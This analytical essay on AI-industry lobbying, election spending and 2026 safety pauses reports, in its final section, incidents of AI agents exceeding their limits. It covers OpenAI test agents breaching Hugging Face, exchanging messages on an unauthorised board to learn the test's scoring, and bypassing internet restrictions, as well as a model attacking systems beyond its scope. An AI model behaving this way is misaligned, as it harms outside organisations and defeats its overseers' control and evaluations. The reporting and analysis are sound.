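In autumn 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a speech at an AI safety conference in Berkeley and then published it as an essay. He described a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. He argued that with AI, people have turned on the light and found a real creature, which they must understand before they can live with it safely.

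David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X in October that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He claimed that the company was frightening people to get laws that would overload start-ups with paperwork. Amodei answered that SB 53's heaviest requirements did not apply to companies with revenue below $500 million. Zeff, who had heard the speech, thought it a genuine account of Clark's doubts, and noted that a sophisticated strategy would probably not involve making an enemy of the federal government. Sacks complained that Anthropic consistently presented itself as a foe of the administration.

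The charge depends less on Clark's sincerity than on what Anthropic's proposals would do. The company had an interest in the law because it already published a safety plan and could comply cheaply. It also had ways to influence legislation, and at least in 2024 it asked for changes and got several. On present evidence, the charge fails on its claim about start-ups. SB 53 spares small companies most of its burden, and Anthropic had asked for higher thresholds for altered models in SB 1047. A start-up that grew past SB 53's threshold would face new costs, but by then it would have hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

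In its documented requests, Anthropic mostly asked for changes that would make SB 1047 easier on developers, including itself. Some of these changes, such as more time to report incidents, would have reduced what the public learned. This is close to what most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared, which was that industry influence would weaken rules. Anthropic can reply that a narrower bill had a better chance of becoming law and would have done less harm if legislators had misjudged the technology. Whether the changes went against the public interest depends on how well the original provisions would have worked, which nobody knows.

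The same test applies to the opponents. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and OpenAI had large interests and easy access, and the bill failed. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, later became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and joined Sacks in calling safety advocates out of touch. The jail story is the best example of opponents telling people something the bill's text did not support. To establish narrative capture, a critic would still have to show that legislators or the public believed the story and acted on it. To establish regulatory capture, the critic would have to show that the veto left the public worse off. Reasonable people disagreed about that, including some with no money at stake. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

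### OpenAI's subpoenas

In the same week as Sacks's post, Jason Kwon defended OpenAI's decision to subpoena Encode, the group formerly known as Encode Justice. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. According to Zeff, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent broad subpoenas to Encode and six other non-profits that had criticised the company. OpenAI asked for their communications about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and asked Encode about its support for SB 53.

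Kwon wrote that after Musk sued OpenAI, several organisations had opposed the company's plans to restructure, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. He wrote that this "raised transparency questions about who was funding them and whether there was any coordination." A company facing a lawsuit from a rich competitor may reasonably ask whether he is paying its other critics. Safety groups often depend on a few wealthy donors, and the public has an interest in knowing who those donors are.

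The request about SB 53 is harder to justify, because a campaign for a state safety law has no obvious connection with Musk's claim that OpenAI betrayed a charity. A small non-profit also has to spend time and money responding to a subpoena, even if it has nothing to hide. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety group that received no subpoena, said that OpenAI meant to silence and intimidate critics. He added that many people in AI safety also criticised Musk's company xAI. Several non-profit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Their fear doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to cause it, but the subpoenas could discourage criticism either way, much as OpenAI's exit agreements had done with former employees.

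Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the subpoenas did not look good to him and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career", Zeff reports. He still worked for OpenAI when he testified in Musk's case the following spring, so the company evidently tolerated this much dissent.

### Counting capture in the news

The disputes over SB 1047 and SB 53 are only a few cases. Birhane, Angius and colleagues studied how companies influence AI policy more widely in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles.

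| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move to or from companies, or own shares in them |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through a consortium, organising small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring a law, misreading it, punishing whistleblowers |
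| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, hype, playing down risks, governments repeating industry's framing |

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that they and their colleagues had collected while discussing the subject. To choose the other 75, they searched for coverage of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain from three periods around the AI summits of 2023, 2024 and 2025. From the 24,629 results, they kept Reuters articles with relevant words in the title, chose 181 that seemed to be about regulation, and sampled 75 of those. Two people read each article independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

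The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 170 of them in the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. Ignoring existing laws accounted for 17% and misreading them for 14%, mostly in disputes over competition, privacy, copyright and labour. In 49 articles, someone justified what the researchers regarded as capture. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including talk of an AI race, came third. Articles from early 2025 contained about three mechanisms each on average, compared with two in the earlier periods.

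These figures are a useful catalogue of the arguments that companies and officials make, which closely match those in the letters about SB 1047. The ranking is less secure, because the most common justification appears in only one more article than the second. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers collected the articles. Lobbying appears in 40% of the articles they gathered themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. The two readers often disagreed before they discussed their choices. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35.

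A more basic problem is that Birhane and colleagues label conduct as capture without testing whether policy changed or the public lost. If a minister says that red tape hurts competitiveness, they may code this as a government adopting industry's framing, even if the minister already believed it or is right. A company that breaks a privacy law has not thereby captured the regulator, which may still fine it. The researchers acknowledge that they measured neither the extent of capture nor its causes, yet they call on policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which their count alone cannot justify. They also write that Trump's executive order banned state AI regulation, but according to the title of the news report they cite, the order aimed to prevent it.

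The team's funders, which include the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate, are philanthropies rather than AI companies. That removes one conflict of interest, though such funders may have views about corporate power, just as Open Philanthropy has views about catastrophic risk. A better test of capture would identify specific requests that were written into laws and compare them with requests that failed. Reuters articles from these periods could add little to such a test for California, because the second period ended in June 2024, before Anthropic sent its first letter, and the third began three months after Newsom's veto.

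## 2025 and 2026: election money and paid messages about AI

After arguing with legislators over particular bills, AI companies and investors began spending money on elections. They worked mainly through super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give to candidates directly. Few of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 had named donations as an important channel of influence. By the November 2026 elections, two networks with opposing views on regulation had together spent more than $110 million.

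### Two networks and their donors

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025. The group wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that the group also meant to counter Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's arguments for regulation, and that its supporters included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

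The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. In October 2026, a third committee, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife, Anna.

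Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and support stronger safeguards. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic disclosed giving it $20 million, on condition that none of the money be used to influence federal elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to one of the network's super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and several Anthropic researchers gave between $250,000 and $1 million.

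| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, $25 million; Horowitz, $25 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million; Amodei, $1 million |
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million | $80 million |
| Spent on federal races, according to outside trackers | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Total spending reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |

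The two networks' own figures are much higher than the sums in public filings. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported that Leading the Future announced its $140 million in April 2026, but Citation Needed's tracker shows only about $81 million. Some of the rest may have been pledges that donors never paid, or money held by Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that keeps its donors private. Public First's $63 million is also its own figure. Its Democratic and Republican super PACs had spent $26.4 million by 1 December, and the difference may include state races, issue advertising and transfers to other committees.

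Anthropic's condition keeps its gift out of federal campaigns, but if the gift pays for a non-profit's staff and issue advertising, the non-profit can send more of its other income to super PACs. By the end of September, Public First Action had given its Democratic and Republican arms about $23 million, according to Transformer's donor lists. If it respected Anthropic's condition, all of that money came from donors whose names the public does not know. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised this secrecy, even though the publication generally takes the safety side's concerns seriously.

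Meta concentrated on the states and set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and, in its home state, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. By August 2026, technology companies had put more than $20 million into state races, most of it from Meta and Google, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). State races cost far less than congressional races, and states were passing most of the AI laws.

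### Why the advertisements seldom mention AI

By late February 2026, American Mission had spent about $747,000 supporting Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas, nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf in the primary. The group promoted him without explicitly mentioning AI, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) reported that in Illinois in March, television advertisements and leaflets paid for by the AI and cryptocurrency industries only occasionally alluded to those industries. The Arizona Capitol Times found the same in most of the advertisements for state races.

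An industry has little reason to mention itself if voters dislike it and care more about other issues. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. A candidate's supporters will usually win more votes by talking about prices or immigration than about AI.

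Politicians also notice which of their colleagues the spending helps or hurts. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, a trade group leader who used to work for Google, describes such campaigns as partly a signal. Leading the Future warns politicians that they will become targets if they push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First promises to support those who do push for it. Politicians can understand either message even if none of the advertisements mention AI.

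An advertisement about immigration cannot persuade its viewers of anything about AI risk, which limits what the money can do to public beliefs. But it may affect who sits in Congress and which bills members dare to propose. In the terms used for capture, this is agenda-setting, and most voters never see it happen. Viewers who read that Jobs and Democracy, Think Big or Defending Our Values paid for an advertisement learn nothing about the connection to AI unless they look up the donors.

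### The campaign over Alex Bores

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, was the only race in which the two networks fought each other on a large scale. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first major target.

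By February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First had responded by spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In the end, about $8 million was spent against Bores and $19 million for him. Roughly $15 million of the supporting money came from Public First, and the rest came from other groups that favour regulation. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support a rival, Micah Lasher.

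Leading the Future attacked Bores partly over his earlier job at Palantir, which supplies software to the federal immigration agency ICE. Bores said he had left because of the company's work for ICE. The subject was more damaging to him among Manhattan Democrats than AI regulation, but it was an odd choice for a network whose supporters included a Palantir co-founder.

Each side also tried to show that its spending was working. Public First Action gave reporters a poll that put Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher, while Leading the Future shared one with very different results. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* concluded that the effect of the spending, then $2.55 million, was still very unclear. Neither poll was good evidence, because a campaign group that has paid for several polls can choose which to release.

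Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second. In his victory speech Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and wanted to halt data centre construction.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but that does not show that its money defeated him. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win anyway, and Lasher had millions of dollars in backing from Bloomberg. The spending for Bores was also more than twice the spending against him, so if money translated directly into votes, the AI groups would on balance have helped him.

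Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, makes the opposite claim. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes" of a seat. This is plausible, because the attacks brought national coverage to a little-known state legislator. But many candidates poll badly before voters have heard of them, so Bores would probably have gained some support from an ordinary campaign. The $19 million of advertising in his favor must have helped too. The attacks, the support, the press coverage and Bloomberg's gift all came in the same few months, so nobody can separate their effects using a single election result.

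Leading the Future gained little in that seat. Even if its $8 million decided the race, it replaced the sponsor of the RAISE Act with a co-sponsor. Any larger benefit would have to come from frightening other politicians, and there is little evidence of that. Before the vote, White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little effect on regulation, and that the winning side would use the result as a message. Axios found no sign afterwards that candidates would give up on AI safety. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose transparency bill the White House had pressed him to drop, won his race for the state Senate. However, legislators who quietly decide against sponsoring a bill are much harder to find than those who defy the industry in public.

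### Brockman's donation

In 2018 Brockman wanted OpenAI to be a trusted and unbiased adviser to governments. In 2025 he and his wife gave $25 million to a network that attacked a legislator for sponsoring a safety law. The money did not come from OpenAI, but few politicians would ignore a donation from its president.

When the network launched, Brockman answered the charge of inconsistency by saying that being in favour of AI did not mean being against regulation. Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto made a similar claim after the primary, telling Axios that it would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". That may be sincere, as OpenAI's preference for federal rules over SB 1047 may have been, but the donation affected Bores immediately, while any effect on national safeguards is hypothetical.

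The campaign against Bores caused trouble inside OpenAI. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out amid strong objections from its employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The investor Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to the super PAC, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The employees had more influence than Leading the Future's opponents did, because OpenAI depends on people who could work elsewhere.

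### The results in November 2026

Both networks largely withdrew from close general election races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, Leading the Future said money went further in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and shape their approach to AI policy. Sledge's sources thought the networks had also noticed how unpopular AI had become.

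The Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Among competitive general election races, Leading the Future spent the most to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

| Candidate | Money from the networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million, Leading the Future | Lost |
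| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana House seat | $590,000, Leading the Future | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina House seat | Over $500,000, Leading the Future | Lost |
| Byron Donalds, Republican, governor of Florida | Over $2 million, Leading the Future | Won |
| Ben McAdams, Democrat, Utah House seat | $1.1 million, Leading the Future | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina House seat | Over $1.6 million in the primary, Public First | Won |
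| Scott Wiener, Democrat, California House seat | $3 million to a committee supporting him, Public First | Won |

Public First also helped to elect Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, compared with 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, which had two races still undecided when the wire service did its count.

Leading the Future's score looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates the method with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

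Such a rate is weak evidence that the money changed any results, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning without its help, and eight who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money never changes a vote, it can expect 38.8 winners from the first group and four from the second, or about 43 of 48 (89%). Leading the Future had 41 winners, which is close to that.

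Its defeats are also poor evidence that voters punished candidates for being backed by AI money. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted 12 competitive races called by the next morning in which the two industries had spent money. Their side lost nine of them. The industries had spent $74.7 million in the races they lost and $28.3 million in the races they won. But most of the losing money was from cryptocurrency, and much of it went to Republicans, who might have lost whoever their donors were because Democrats were winning almost everywhere that year.

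Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First had an interest in saying so, since it will need donors for 2028, and several Republicans it supported also lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats in several states campaigned successfully against data centres. That supports the view that being close to the industry had become a burden, but it does not show that voters chose Public First's programme of safety tests and transparency.

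Even a winning candidate may not do what the donor wants. Donalds publicly backed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. McAdams, one of the group's main beneficiaries, said that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails. Access to such members may still be useful, because it is easier to stop a bill than to pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The national law his network wants, which would override state rules, also needs 60 votes.

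### Paid messages outside elections

Campaigners on both sides also pay for messages about issues rather than candidates. The public often learns less about who funds these, because a super PAC has to report its donors but a non-profit that advertises about an issue usually does not. Build American AI runs issue campaigns and what it presents as grassroots organising against stricter rules. Citation Needed describes the effort as an attempt to show broad public support for the industry's agenda. An official who hears from such a campaign cannot easily tell how many of its supporters would have spoken up without it. Public First Action has the same legal form as Build American AI. It may not spend Anthropic's $20 million on federal elections, and the money is for this kind of issue campaign.

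Both sides have also paid social media creators. Opponents of strict regulation have paid influencers to warn about Chinese AI, and ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, has sponsored video creators to warn about extinction. A sponsor can pay creators who already agree with it to say so more often, much as companies fund sympathetic academics. Even when the opinion is sincere, the audience may overestimate how many people hold it.

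With both kinds of sponsorship, viewers need to know that somebody paid, who it was, and whether the sponsor chose the argument or only the subject. A label naming a campaign group shows that somebody paid, and it may show who, unless the group hides its donors. ControlAI's purpose is at least clear from its name and public demands, but someone watching a video about the danger from China has less reason to suspect that the sponsor's real concern may be an American state law.

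The China message does not seem to have worked well in the election. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works on technology, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where it needed to. This is one lobbyist's judgement after a defeat, and it was about the party's message in general, not about influencers. View counts would not settle whether the message worked, because they measure how many people started a video, not whether it changed their views.

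Donors who worry about AI risk also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit whose funders have included Open Philanthropy, supports reporters who cover AI and publishes Transformer, which therefore has a conflict of interest when it reports on AI safety groups. Transformer has criticized Public First's secrecy, which is some evidence that its funders don't dictate its coverage. Outsiders can check its campaign finance figures against official filings, but its choice of what to investigate is harder to assess. Grants can increase the number of stories about catastrophic risk even if every story is accurate, and a newsroom that can't afford an AI reporter may be glad to accept one whose salary a donor pays.

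### Whether the money changed opinion

The polls suggest that voters mostly held their opinions about AI before the money was spent. In March 2026, before the networks had done most of their spending, a majority of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. In the NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The questions differed, so the ten-point gap between the results does not measure a change in opinion. Neither result suggests that Leading the Future had made AI more popular, which its advertisements had seldom tried to do.

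It is less clear how much voters cared. In exit polls, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. That seems inconsistent with the Blue Rose survey, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. Part of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, since months of argument about data centres and a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks came between the two. Part probably comes from the method, because people readily agree that an issue mattered when a pollster names it, but ranking it against others forces them to choose. The exit polls also combined AI with data centres, and a voter may object to a data centre's noise and its effect on electricity bills without having any view on superintelligence.

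Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. These votes are better evidence of opinion than the candidates' results, because people were voting on the data centres themselves rather than on a party. They provide little evidence of voters' views on extinction or safety testing, the issues Public First's donors care about most.

The industry groups' heavy spending may still have drawn attention to AI, a subject that most voters had ignored. Axios thought it had, and the fight over Bores turned a local primary into national news. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". If he is right, executives' own statements about their products shaped public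 opinion more than their side's advertisements did.

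## 2026: company warnings, pauses and the White House accord

In 2026, voters and officials had more to judge in the AI companies' conduct than in their advertisements. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, limited access to a powerful model and, while preparing to sell shares, asked the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, stopped parts of its training and shelved a release. For most of these events, the main source was the company itself.

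### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, was slightly softer: the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training.

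On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by" the promise because of stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

That argument has some force, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A promise to pause requires nothing of a company until its models outrun its safeguards, so its value as a signal depended on Anthropic keeping it even when pausing would be a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic is now free to keep training when its safeguards fall behind, but it has lost some of the trust that the promise had earned.

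GovAI writes that company frameworks like the old policy also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Under SB 53, however, a developer writes its own safety plan and can rewrite it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that a company can write one document for the law and another that it really uses.

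Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, reports on risk, a procedure for outside review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. By 26 May it had revised the policy three more times. It published a marked-up comparison with each revision, so outsiders could see every change, though they could not prevent any.

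The outside review had some effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. In May METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to change its public report in line with the update. Readers can see what changed between the two reviews, which isn't possible with most company safety claims.

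### Claude Mythos and the charge of marketing

In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Critics called this marketing, as they had when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The restriction drew attention to the model and let Anthropic choose who its first customers would be.

Outside tests supported the claim that the model was unusually capable. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more, against about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and warned that its test was unreliable above 16 hours. That test covers long technical tasks in general. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provided more direct evidence on hacking in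 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), with results ahead of the trend since 2024.

These results make it hard to maintain that Anthropic invented the danger. They do not show that the restriction prevented any attacks, or that Anthropic disliked the publicity. But unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had many customers who would have paid for a stronger model. In its prospectus, Anthropic said that limiting Mythos had potentially cost it near-term revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the claim deserves more weight than a blog post, but "potentially" commits Anthropic to very little. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it could have used the same chips to run its other models for customers, and the loss would have been small.

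The US government later put export controls on Anthropic's models, then lifted them. A company trying to increase sales would not want such controls, so they are some evidence against the idea that alarming claims only help a company. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are, since officials may get much of their information about a model from the company that built it. Anthropic was also fighting the Department of War's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation whatever the outcome.

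Anthropic also limited outside testing. In September it declined to let the UK institute test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute. The institute had tested earlier models with Anthropic's cooperation, but it had no power to require access.

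### Who told the story of the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

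On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, all published reports. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers.

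Hugging Face could examine its own servers, but OpenAI had the agents' instructions and messages in its records, so outside investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn why the agents had attacked. Even so, the public record of this incident is better than that of Altman's dismissal, where OpenAI published only a summary of a law firm's findings. Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI, and METR published its analysis under its own name.

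The story changed as other people retold it. In September Dario Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed members for the group's success. He called the event "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", which is accurate but easy to misread. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described a joint project between the two companies, although Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in. The mistake makes OpenAI look better, but there is no sign that OpenAI caused it. Journalists working quickly from a rival's essay could easily have made it themselves.

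Amodei also urged readers not to see the intrusion as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. In late July Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Amodei's point was fair to OpenAI and also helped his argument, since a shared problem calls for a remedy that binds every company.

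### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI held back work several times after the intrusion. The details come mainly from its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Reinforcement learning, mentioned in the first row, is training in which a model tries things and receives a reward for success.

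| When | What OpenAI held back | What led to it | When it was to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run of this kind | The Hugging Face intrusion and concern about a new model's hacking skill | After two weeks for the first, 28 August for the second |
| Late September | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September | Once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
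| October | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | No date reported in September |

The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

These are the year's best candidates for costly signals, though whether they qualify depends partly on how much they cost. OpenAI has not published a figure for the cost of its August pause. The Business Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI's sales were running at over $40 billion a year, and by the end of September Axios' unnamed sources put the rate near $70 billion. If those reports are right, the pause did not visibly hurt sales. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September, so it had a new model to sell whether or not training had stopped for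 two weeks.

The shelved release probably cost more. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised sales by 10%, which is an invented figure. At $70 billion a year, each week of delay would then cost

0.10 × $70 billion / 52 ≈ $135 million

and ten weeks would cost about $1.35 billion. That is a lot of money, but Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If releasing the model risked another incident that would cut the valuation by just 1%, or $14 billion, a one-in-ten chance of such an incident would be enough to justify the ten-week delay. A company that cared only about its investors might have made the same decision.

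A model that exceeds its authorised scope is also a bad product, because customers do not want an agent that attacks systems they never mentioned. The UK AI Security Institute found this tendency in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, the model completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. OpenAI's decision to shelve the next model is good evidence that its leaders believed the internal tests, but because they had a real product defect to worry about, it is poor evidence of what they think about human extinction.

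Outsiders relied mostly on OpenAI to tell them that it had paused and when it resumed. An outright lie about the pauses is unlikely, because many employees would have known. It is much harder to tell from outside how much work continued under another name, or how much the company would have postponed anyway.

### The call to pace the frontier

Employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that linked to the letter's website. He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons. AI, he wrote, had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process that I. J. Good imagined in 1965. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging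 Face, but more capable, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The second claim is unusually easy to check because it gives a date. Amodei wrote that a swarm *could* become capable of this, so the absence of a disaster by September 2027 would not refute him. Testing what agents can do in simulated networks would be a fairer check.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. AI companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second is hard for companies to take alone because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government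 support.

He wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models, and that proposals to slow down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. This is a reasonable scientific argument, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, since a pause in 2023 would have come just after the company put its first model on sale, when OpenAI was far better known.

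The other executives supported different parts of the proposal. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and promised to let evaluators in too. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the event that had alarmed Amodei, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

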